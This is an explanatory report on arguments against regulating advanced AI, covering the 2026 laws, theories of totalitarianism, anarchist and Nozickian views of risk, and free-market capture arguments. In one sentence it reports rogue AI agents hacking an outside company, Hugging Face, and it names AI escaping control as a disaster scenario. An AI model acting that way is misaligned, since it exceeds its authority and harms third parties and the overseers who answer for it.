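# Objections to Regulating Advanced AI: Anarchism, Free Markets and the Charge of Totalitarianism

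## What regulating AI means, and what would count as totalitarian

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means binding public rules on how people build, sell or use AI systems, enforced by inspection or penalties, so a company's voluntary promises don't count. In the mid-2020s the European Union and several American states wrote such rules for the most capable AI models. Some critics think that no state has the right to make these rules, some think that markets and courts would do the job better, and others fear that a government able to control AI would have to be, or would soon become, totalitarian. Supporters of regulation think that AI could do irreparable harm, and they want somebody with legal powers to act before it happens.

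Plan A, a 2026 proposal for an American and Chinese deal on AI, would require every data centre that hosts AI chips to register with the government and admit inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, compares this to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and are inspected, doctors and patients deal with paperwork and occasional shortages, and everybody else is unaffected. The post reports that several critics had called the plan's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon" (a panopticon is a prison in which one guard can watch every cell), but it quotes them only in passing and omits their reasoning.

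He distinguishes two ways a rule can reduce freedom. It can forbid something people want to do, or its enforcement can give the state new powers and provoke evasion, as the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. Requiring data centres to register forbids very little that people want to do, so calling it a "panopticon" makes sense only as a claim about the effects of enforcement.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, which lawmakers often measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers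 train these models on AI chips, specialised data-centre processors quite unlike the chips in phones and laptops. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000, so a rule on AI chips need not affect home computers.

Open-weight models complicate regulation. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards later or switch the model off, but nobody can do either to copies that other people have already downloaded.

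### Measures, from light to heavy

"Regulating AI" can mean something as light as making companies pay for harm they cause, or as heavy as monitoring every computer in the country. The table lists the main measures, roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Measure | What happens | Whom it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts make those responsible pay for harm after it has happened | Developers and users whose systems injure someone |
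| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Usually a small number of large developers |
| Audits | Outsiders check whether a developer keeps to its plans | The same developers, and their auditors |
| Licensing | A developer needs permission before training or releasing a model | Every developer within the rule, newcomers included |
| Tracking of AI chips | Officials learn who holds the chips and where | Chip makers, cloud firms, owners of data centres |
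| Caps on training | The law limits how capable a new model may be, or how much compute goes into it; a pause is a cap of this kind | Frontier developers, and everyone who would have used the next model |
| Bans on certain research | The law forbids a line of work altogether | Researchers, perhaps including academics and amateurs |
| Monitoring of everyone | The state watches what people do on their own machines | The whole population |

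The order of the rows is approximate. A licence that officials grant to every applicant restricts people less than a chip register that officials abuse, and a research ban could affect fewer people than a broad liability rule. But only the last row covers people who have nothing to do with building AI. Much of the argument about surveillance is about whether a state could enforce the caps and bans without it.

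### The law at the end of 2026

The new laws mostly require disclosure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since the start of 2026, large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028 (dates from Tam, *United States*). Illinois was the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Many of the Illinois law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Freeman Mathis & Gary, *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*). The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard.

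The European Union has gone further up the table. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These are serious powers held by very few people. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The publicly reported steps so far are mostly questions. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.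 By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The American federal government has preferred promises to regulation. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), so it is not regulation in the sense used here. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met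 with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Safeguards called "voluntary" can result from government pressure. Astral Codex Ten describes a temporary government ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism. The ban ended once the company promised extra safeguards. According to that account, other developers now hold models back until they can satisfy officials, though no settled rule requires this. Someone who worries about arbitrary power might well prefer a statute to this informal pressure.

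Export controls already partly track AI chips. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Chip Security Act would go further by having the department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), but Congress had not yet passed that bill. Both measures are meant to keep chips from China. A general register of data centres, like the one Plan A proposes, would be a further step.

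Neither the EU nor the three states require developers to get a licence before training a model. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would create a narrow power to stop one. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The disaster would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft, which is one of several competing proposals. Their prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues relay a report that one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which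 AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

Some proposals would pause that work altogether, or prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone could enforce the pause without a better definition. He asks whether it would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline.

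### What totalitarianism is

In everyday speech, people may call any overbearing government "totalitarian". Political theorists gave the word a narrower meaning to describe Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, which they saw as different in kind from earlier dictatorships.

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt distinguished totalitarianism from ordinary tyranny. She argued that a tyrant stops people from acting together in politics but largely leaves them their families, work and private thoughts. Totalitarian rulers go after those as well. They rule isolated individuals through terror and through an ideology presented as an explanation of all history. The terror grows after real opposition has gone, and by then the police pursue people for belonging to a class or race defined as an enemy in the ideology, rather than for anything they have done.

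Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski wanted something easier to apply. In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956) they listed six features that such regimes have together:

- an official ideology that covers every part of life
- a single mass party, usually under one leader
- terror by the party and the secret police
- a near-monopoly of mass communication
- a near-monopoly of weapons
- central direction of the whole economy

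Critics object that the list describes two regimes at their worst and fits even the later Soviet Union poorly. Any single feature is also weak evidence that a state is totalitarian, since every functioning state controls most of the heavy weapons.

In the 1960s, the political scientist Juan Linz used Franco's Spain to distinguish authoritarian regimes from totalitarian ones. He called Franco's dictatorship authoritarian because the Church, the army and business kept some independence, the regime had a mentality more than a worked-out ideology, and it mostly wanted its subjects passive. A totalitarian regime tolerates no independent centre of power and requires people to take part in the party, the youth league and rallies. By this distinction, a law regulating AI could do real damage to political freedom and still fall well short of totalitarianism.

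For the purposes of this report, totalitarianism is rule that seeks to control the whole of social and private life and permits no independent institutions. Five questions follow from the three accounts:

1. Does the state claim authority over private life in general, or only over a named activity?
2. Can courts, legislatures, newspapers, firms and churches still oppose the government, and sometimes win?
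3. Must people profess an official doctrine and take part in movements that serve it?
4. Does the state punish people for what they are or might become, or only for acts that a published law forbids?
5. Does the state, or one party, control nearly all communication and economic life?

The first two questions matter most because they make up the definition. A state that fails the second but leaves private life mostly alone is authoritarian rather than totalitarian. The questions apply to a whole system of rule, so a single statute can at most move a country closer to totalitarianism. Each measure in the table can be judged by which answers it would shift, and how far.

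### Four objections

Critics of AI regulation often make four objections in one breath, though a good reply to one may do nothing to the rest.

One objection to regulating AI is that the state has no right to regulate. Philosophical anarchists hold that no state has a right to be obeyed merely because it is the state. Someone who believes this can also believe that AI is very dangerous and that a competent regulator would reduce the danger. Evidence about AI's risks or the results of regulation does not answer this objection, because the objection is about the state's authority.

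Another objection is that the state has no need to regulate AI. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in *Debate*, a 2023 exchange with Ronald Bailey in the magazine *Reason*. Hanson wrote that AI is mostly mathematics and software, which governments regulate lightly, that firms test software closely, and that faulty software mainly hurts the firm that sells it and its customers. He also thought human-level AI was probably many decades away. His claim about who gets hurt looks weaker after July 2026, when rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. One break-in does not prove that markets and courts are inadequate, but it harmed a third party, and Hanson himself thought regulation works best for that kind of harm.

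Another objection is that the state will regulate AI badly. Hanson also argued that regulators learn by trial and error from known failures, and that nobody yet knew how future AI would fail. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites as a precedent a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Another worry is regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

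This objection usually applies to a particular measure, and many who raise it accept lighter ones. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier development is a bad idea, but they want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise and access to information, so that governments can regulate competently if they must. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

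The last objection, made by the investor Peter Thiel among others, is that the regulating state will become a tyrant. This is mainly a prediction, so a critic can accept that a register of data centres changes none of the five answers and still expect the powers behind it to grow. The same fear can also lead people to demand more law. In the *Reason* exchange, Bailey argued for regulation because he feared what governments would do with AI. He wrote that cameras joined to face recognition could leave a country "drifting into turnkey totalitarianism", and he wanted a ban on real-time facial recognition by government agents. The EU's AI Act already contains part of such a ban. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act prohibits social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

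## The anarchist case, and whether anyone may stop a risky act

Philosophical anarchists object to regulating AI on the grounds that a government's command does not in itself give people a reason to obey. People may still obey a law because they fear the penalty, think the law does good, or believe that breaking it would be wrong anyway.

### The right to be obeyed

Robert Paul Wolff (1970) argued from definitions in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, part of his book *In Defense of Anarchism*. Authority is the right to command and be obeyed, whereas power is the ability to make people comply. A thief with a gun has power over his victim, but nobody thinks the victim has a duty to hand over the wallet. Wolff defined a state as a group of people with supreme authority in a territory, so a legitimate state exists only if its subjects have a duty to obey it.

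Wolff argues that because people can choose what to do and reason about their choices, they always have a duty to be autonomous, which means taking responsibility for their actions. They must find out the facts, predict the results and make the final decision themselves. An autonomous person may do what somebody tells him, but not because he was told to, which is what obedience means. If everyone has a continuing duty to be autonomous, then nobody can have a duty to obey, and no state has the right to rule.

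On a sinking ship, for example, a passenger might follow the captain's orders for manning the lifeboats because everyone else is following them and confusion would do harm. He would do the same if another passenger had started giving the orders. He complies without accepting that the captain has a right to command him. Wolff thought an anarchist could likewise keep the laws of his own country for the reasons a tourist keeps the laws of Britain, namely prudence and the value of public order.

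This argument does not entitle developers to do as they like with AI. A developer who accepted it would have no duty to obey a licensing office merely because the law required it, but he would still have to find out what his model might do to other people and decide whether releasing it was right. If the licensing rules were sensible, he would often have good reason to follow them.

Wolff also partly admitted a weakness in the argument. He allowed that a patient may reasonably leave medical decisions to a doctor, and he wondered whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to defer. If good reasons can outweigh the duty of autonomy when the expert is a doctor, they might also do so when the expert is a competent safety inspector. A reviewer in the journal Social Anarchism raised a different objection, that people are too bound up with one another for a sharp line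 between "me" and "you" to make sense.

Michael Huemer (2025), in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of autonomy. He asks only that governments follow the moral rules that everyone already applies to private people. His book *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) opens with a story, which the think tank IEET retells. A village has vandals and no state to deal with them, so you and your family patrol the streets with guns, catch the vandals and lock them in your basement for a few years. You then ask the neighbours for money to fund the patrol, and you lock up anyone who refuses. Huemer expects most people to find this immoral. Governments do much the same under the names of policing, prison and taxation, and he asks what gives them the right.

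Huemer rejects the usual justifications for state authority. He told the University of Colorado (2011) that "the only thing that's wrong with" the idea that citizens once agreed to a social contract "is that it's false." Defenders of the contract say that people accept it tacitly by staying in the country. Huemer replies that a householder can tell his guests to obey or leave only because he owns the house, and the state doesn't own the country. He also thinks elections don't give the state authority, because if three people out of five vote to take the other two's money, it is still theft. He concludes that nobody has a "content-independent" right to rule, meaning a right to enforce rules whether or not they are good.

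A commenter on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that property rights may also need a state to uphold them, in which case Huemer can't take ownership of the house for granted while treating the state as illegitimate. This is a fair objection to his libertarian conclusions about taxation, but a weaker one to the demand that a government justify each use of force.

### Government by scientists

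Licensing frontier AI would give considerable power to technical experts. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin attacked rule by experts in *God and the State*, written in 1871. He imagined an academy of the most illustrious scientists, moved only by love of truth, who write laws in perfect agreement with the latest discoveries. He called this a monstrosity. He argued that science is always incomplete, so forcing all of life to fit its latest results would maim people. He also thought that a public that obeyed laws it revered but didn't understand would lose the ability to think. And he expected power to soon corrupt the academicians, who would give up science to stay in office and keep society stupid so that it went on needing them.

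Bakunin accepted expertise. "In the matter of boots, I refer to the authority of the bootmaker," he wrote. But he insisted on consulting several experts and comparing their opinions, and let none of them force their advice on him. A newer translation of the passage, *What is Authority*, includes his conclusion that anarchists reject all legislation, even when elected assemblies pass it, because it always ends up serving a dominant minority.

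His warning about officials who perpetuate their own power is serious, and it applies to honest scientists as much as to corrupt ones. But he stated it as a social law without exceptions, and much of his evidence was the sluggishness of existing academies. He was also attacking a body that would rule all of society, and an office that can only halt a training run has much less opportunity to dull the public's judgment.

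Anarchists could use another of Bakunin's arguments against the AI companies. He thought that no single person could master all the sciences and every branch of social life. If such a "universal man" did appear and tried to impose his authority, he argued, society would have to drive him out to keep everyone else from sinking into slavery and imbecility. Bakunin had a human genius in mind, but a firm that owned a superintelligence and used it to direct other people's affairs would be in much the same position, and he probably wouldn't have wanted to leave it alone.

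### Technology the state can't reach

Some anarchists are more concerned with what states are able to do than with what they have a right to do. Timothy May (1988), in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, predicted that cryptography would put much of economic life beyond the reach of governments. He later read the manifesto at the 1992 founding meeting of the Cypherpunks, a group that promoted encryption to protect privacy. Encryption hides what people send, and rerouting messages through many computers hides who sent them, so two people could do business without learning each other's legal names. Officials would struggle to tax or control trade they couldn't see. May conceded that many of the state's worries would be valid, since people could use anonymous markets even to buy assassination and extortion. He thought the technology would spread anyway. That may be true, but it isn't a reason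 to welcome the technology.

May was relying on personal computers and fast networks, and frontier AI has developed differently. The Windows on Theory blog post *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which were also large, expensive and useful to armies. Developers have made AI more capable by adding compute, data and electricity, so the work has moved into ever larger data centres. A frontier training run is therefore hard to hide from the state. May's prediction fits open-weight models much better, because people can share them like any other file.

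### What anarchists write about AI

Anarchists today disagree about whether AI is worth having. *Anarchists on … AI*, a reading list from the anarchist magazine Organise, collects views from across the movement, including an April 2026 article published under the name Ned Ludd, "Stop Talking About AI… Start Talking About Techno-Fascism".

The anarchist writer ziq (2026), in *Generative AI Isn’t Your Friend*, attacks the common left-wing view that AI is just a tool and capitalism is the real problem. ziq argues that companies develop technology to suit their own needs, such as surveillance and control, and that it would be just as bad under new management. ziq would rather people abandon and dismantle it. *Fairy Dust and Toxic Waste* (Ignatius, 2026) also rejects AI and what its subtitle calls "the World it Serves".

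Other anarchists think people could take over the technology. World Ecology (2026) describes a tradition that opposed the owners of industry but not machines themselves, and points to cases in which production continued without hierarchies. On this view, people should intervene in how AI is developed and managed, and direct it towards emancipation.

Free-market anarchists are friendlier still. A June 2026 article in Mises Wire argues that the burden of proof lies with those who trust the state, because states have killed millions of people, whereas the mayhem of anarchy is conjecture. The article predicts that AI will be a great force for liberation if it stays dispersed among competing users, firms and communities. Such dispersal is doubtful while the most capable models need giant data centres. *Why You Need to Become a Neuro-Punk Right Now*, another essay from June 2026, addresses this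 problem. It predicts that corporate AI will be closed and unaccountable, but opposes a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the state to license advanced systems. It proposes instead that people run advanced models on their own hardware, which would require breaking Nvidia's monopoly on chips.

An anarchist who wants powerful AI in everyone's hands has an obvious reason to oppose licensing. ziq opposes both licensing and the AI that would be licensed, and so has no reason to defend a company's freedom to train the next model. May noticed a similar division among the early Cypherpunks. Some were anarcho-capitalists, who want markets to replace the state entirely, while others cared only about privacy or wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

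### Stopping a dangerous neighbour

Even if Wolff and Huemer are right that no state has authority, it may still be permissible to stop AI developers, because private people may sometimes use force. Suppose a man's experiment in his garage might kill everyone on the street, and he has refused his neighbours' requests to stop. Most people would think the neighbours may cut off his electricity or hold him back, provided the danger is real and nothing gentler will work.

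Huemer accepts this kind of force. In one of his examples, a lifeboat is taking on water and too few passengers are willing to bail. If persuasion fails, someone with a gun may force the others to help. That person may use only as much coercion as it takes to save the boat, and gains no right to rule the passengers afterwards, redistribute their money or tell them what to eat. Anyone on board could do the same, so the person isn't claiming any special authority. Huemer also lists self-defence and the defence of innocent third parties as exceptions to his general presumption against coercion. He doesn't think his argument alone requires abolishing the state, which he says should keep operating unless something else would also prevent widespread violence.

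Under Huemer's test, officials may stop a dangerous AI project whenever a private person in their place would be justified in doing so. So even if the state has no authority, it doesn't follow that AI must be left alone. Each rule must still meet a demanding standard. A narrow power to halt a project that threatens to kill bystanders might meet it, and so might inspections, if nobody could detect the danger without them. A licence that mostly protected established firms would fail, even if a legislature had voted for it.

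This would not license a frightened person to damage a data centre, because private violence of this sort fails Huemer's own conditions. The lifeboat passenger can see the water coming in and has already tried persuasion. Somebody who fears an AI project usually has only a prediction that other informed people dispute, and he could still try to persuade courts and legislatures. An attack would also be very unlikely to end the danger, since other developers would carry on.

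The lifeboat case is easy in one respect, because the boat will sink unless somebody acts, whereas the garage experiment will probably be harmless. A commenter on Huemer's essay complained that once he allows threats in an emergency, he has no principle for deciding where to stop. Believers in natural rights have found it very hard to set that limit.

### Forbidding risks, or charging for them

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, tried to show that a minimal state, limited to protecting people's rights, could arise without violating anyone's rights. He was answering anarchists who asked what right a state has to stop people from punishing wrongdoers themselves. Private punishment may fall on the innocent, so Nozick needed a theory of when one person may forbid another to take risks.

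He pictured each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. One problem with letting people cross it if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off, is that the victim gets no share of the gains. Suppose a film crew would pay up to $1,000 to use a garden, and the owner would accept as little as $400. If they bargained beforehand, they might settle anywhere in between. If the crew can walk in and compensate her later, she gets $400 and the crew keeps the whole benefit of the deal.

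Fear is the more interesting problem. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," he will spend the month afraid. Even if the attacker compensates the people he injures, nobody compensates all the others who were afraid. Nozick added that money may not make up for some injuries, and that the person who causes them may be unable to pay.

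Forbidding every crossing doesn't work either. People cause accidents with the best of intentions, and punishing everyone who causes one would make life very insecure. Often nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, so nobody can ask for the victim's consent. Forbidding every act that risks a crossing would be even less workable, because an enormous number of ordinary activities put somebody in slight danger. Nozick observed that a mine or a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers. People allow trains and forbid the roulette because trains are valuable. But he conceded that in a state of nature, where there is no government, no central body has the right to make such decisions.

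One could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid acts that exceed some threshold. Nozick saw no principled place for natural-rights theorists to put it. They hold that stealing even a penny violates somebody's rights, and a threshold equal to the certain loss of a penny would rule out most of ordinary life. He listed three policies for a risky act:

- forbid it, and punish it even if it turns out to be harmless
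- allow it, provided the person who does it compensates anyone actually harmed
- allow it, provided he compensates everyone exposed to the risk

Compensating everyone exposed to a risk would be fairest, but the bookkeeping would be enormous. The legal philosopher Charles Fried had suggested a simpler bargain, in which people let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each wants the same freedom. Compensating only the people harmed is much cheaper, but those who are killed can't receive the money. As a partial remedy, Nozick suggested that a company could buy from many living people the right to any payment due on their deaths.

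Some people couldn't afford to compensate anyone they hurt. Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anybody, so a ban puts him at a disadvantage for the sake of other people's safety. Nozick concluded that others may forbid him to drive only if they compensate him for that disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. His "principle of compensation" applies this to anyone disadvantaged by a ban on acts that only *might* harm others. It also discourages pointless bans, because if the extra safety is worth less to the public than the compensation, they won't be willing to pay it, and he can go on driving.

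Nozick thought that some people who are stopped from doing something risky are owed no compensation. You owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and residents owe nothing to a factory owner they stop from using an unusually dangerous process, because he can make money in other ways and is left no worse off than everyone else. By this standard, a frontier developer that had to abandon one dangerous model but could still sell others would get no compensation. A rule that stopped ordinary people from using software their work depended on would be closer to the case of the driver, and those who wanted the rule might owe these people compensation.

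Whether anyone may stop a risky act depends a lot on how the act is described, as Nozick admitted. Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous way of "having fun", and everyone is free to have fun. An AI company would presumably describe a training run, similarly, as writing software.

### Risks that come to nothing

Peter Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that natural-rights theories in the tradition of John Locke can't strike the right balance on pollution and risk. If property rights are as strict as Lockeans say, a factory violates them whenever its smoke drifts over a neighbour's land, and enforcing them would restrict much of the freedom Lockeans want to protect. Yet the same theories may be too lenient about dangers that never lead to damage, which Railton thought should especially trouble Lockeans who see rights as an expression of respect for persons. For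 example, an AI project that might have killed everyone but didn't would have damaged nobody's property.

Others also doubted that Nozick had solved the problem. Joshua Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's solution "radically mistaken" and blamed the method of starting from a state of nature. Aaron Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, proposed a right against risks that people impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally, and a liberty to act in other ways. Under this proposal, the care a person takes matters more than the exact probability of harm. A developer who ignored warnings from his own tests would violate such a right even if no harm resulted.

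The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard gave a much stricter answer. *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* starts from the premise that law is a form of violence, which only certain wrongs can justify. His book *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) allows force in self-defence only against an overt act that poses an immediate and direct threat. In a 1977 essay, he had already objected to Nozick that if fear of other people's risky activities can justify coercion, it can justify any tyranny.

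Rothbard's rule gives a real reason to leave AI developers alone, since it is hard to say when training a model becomes an attack on anyone. But under the same rule, the neighbours would have to wait until the garage experiment started to go wrong, when it might be too late to stop it. They would be safe only if they had clear, early warning of the danger.

Other libertarians were less sure. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), an article in the Cato Institute's journal, asked when anyone may stop a person from imposing a risk, and its examples included nuclear reactors and laboratories that hold virulent organisms. *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review of Nozick in the libertarian magazine Reason, described a machine that would probably never explode but might destroy the whole neighbourhood if it did. The reviewer left readers to judge Nozick's answer, but offered anarchists a different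 reply. If two private protection agencies used different but equally safe legal procedures, neither would have the right to impose its own on the other. They would have to negotiate, and might end up as a loose confederation unlike any ordinary state. An anarchist who accepts this argument can agree that somebody may switch off the machine without agreeing that it has to be a government.

### A drive across town and a 1% chance of killing everyone

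Suppose a driver crossing town has a one in ten million chance of causing a crash that kills two bystanders, and a laboratory plans an AI project with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected deaths in each case are the chance of disaster multiplied by the number of people who would die.

| | The drive | The AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
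| Deaths if it happens | 2 | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 0.0000002 | 80 million |
| People left to compensate | The victims' families | Nobody |

The project's expected toll is 400 trillion times the driver's, but the total isn't all that matters. An American's lifetime chance of dying on the roads is also roughly 1%, and people put up with it. In return they can use the roads, and they impose much the same risk on one another, which is Fried's bargain. Very few of the 8 billion could impose a comparable risk on the laboratory, and most of them would not have been asked to accept this one.

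Compensation fails as well. After a fatal crash, an insurer can still pay the victim's family. If the AI project killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, including any company that had bought up the rights to death payments. The laboratory could try paying everyone in advance for the risk, but even $10,000 per person would total $80 trillion, and many people would refuse any amount. The remaining option is prohibition, and by Nozick's standard the laboratory could claim no compensation for being prohibited as long as it had other profitable work. Huemer's lifeboat rule would allow somebody to stop the project if nothing gentler would work. Rothbard would presumably still require an overt act before anyone could intervene.

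All of this assumes the 1% probability, which people dispute and nobody has measured. Relying on expected deaths also makes force too easy to justify when the number of possible victims is so large. A one in a billion chance of killing everyone still comes to eight expected deaths, which would be enough to condemn a project even if the story behind the estimate were far-fetched. If that were sufficient, anyone could claim a right to coerce others by describing a terrible enough catastrophe, as Rothbard feared. Whoever wants to use force therefore needs good evidence that the disaster could really happen, however large it would be.

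The developer might also say that the project would probably cure diseases, and would save more than 80 million lives on average. A believer in natural rights would still object, because he thinks nobody may gamble with other people's lives just because the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. But then he has to explain why he allows trains, which also put other people's lives at risk.

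## The free-market case for leaving AI unregulated

Free-market critics of AI regulation mostly accept that the state may stop dangerous acts. But they doubt that a regulator would pick the right acts to stop, and they expect everyone else to suffer the consequences of its mistakes. Most want police and courts to apply existing laws, and legislatures to pass few or no laws specifically for AI.

### What regulators can't know

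The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He wrote that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which ship is sailing half empty this week. It is scattered among millions of people, so a committee of experts couldn't collect it the way it could collect scientific knowledge. A planner would have to know all of this in advance, whereas prices let people act on facts they have never learned. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

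Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, made a similar case for new technology in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and anyone who wants to restrict them should have to show serious harm. In the 1990s the American government mostly let internet companies build without asking permission, and Thierer credits this policy with much of their later success. He argues that if officials base policy on the worst case, the best case will never happen. *The Folly of AI Regulation* (Yun, 2024) also recommends the restraint that governments showed towards the early internet.

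General-purpose AI makes harms even harder to foresee. In an interview for AEI's *Regulating AI*, the researcher Bronwyn Howell points out that taking precautions presumes we know which harms to look for. With a new medicine, the people who might be hurt are fairly obviously those who take it, and earlier testing gives some idea of a safe dose. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a model that people can use for almost anything.

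Hayek's argument is very good on the uses of AI and much weaker on catastrophes. Prices carry information about costs that somebody pays, but a developer can't learn from any price how likely its next model is to escape control. The most useful evidence on that question is in the test results of a few companies, not scattered among millions of people, and a disclosure law would spread it more widely. Winter and Bullock argue that uncertainty about future systems is a reason to build government expertise early, because doing so takes years.

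*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that requiring a very high standard of proof before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. It notes that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Thierer himself allows precaution where a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so he and supporters of regulation disagree partly about whether frontier AI meets those conditions.

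### Who gains from the rules

Even a well-informed regulator might serve the wrong people. George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth millions to each established firm, which will pay for lobbyists to get it, while each customer loses too little to fight it. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks competed with the railways.

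Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds to close liquor shops on Sundays, which brought more business to bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied this to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his investments would gain from fewer rules.

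Trump administration officials have made the charge against Anthropic in particular. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, wrote in October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In September, Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (quoted in The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*).

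The laws passed so far don't fit the charge very well. The Illinois law exempts smaller developers from many of its duties, so a start-up avoids costs that Anthropic has to bear. A licence with large fixed costs and no such exemption would fit the charge much better. Firms can also capture policy by preventing rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that when Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. And a company may profit from a warning that is true, just as Yandle's bootleggers made money from Sunday closing whether or not the Baptists were right about drink.

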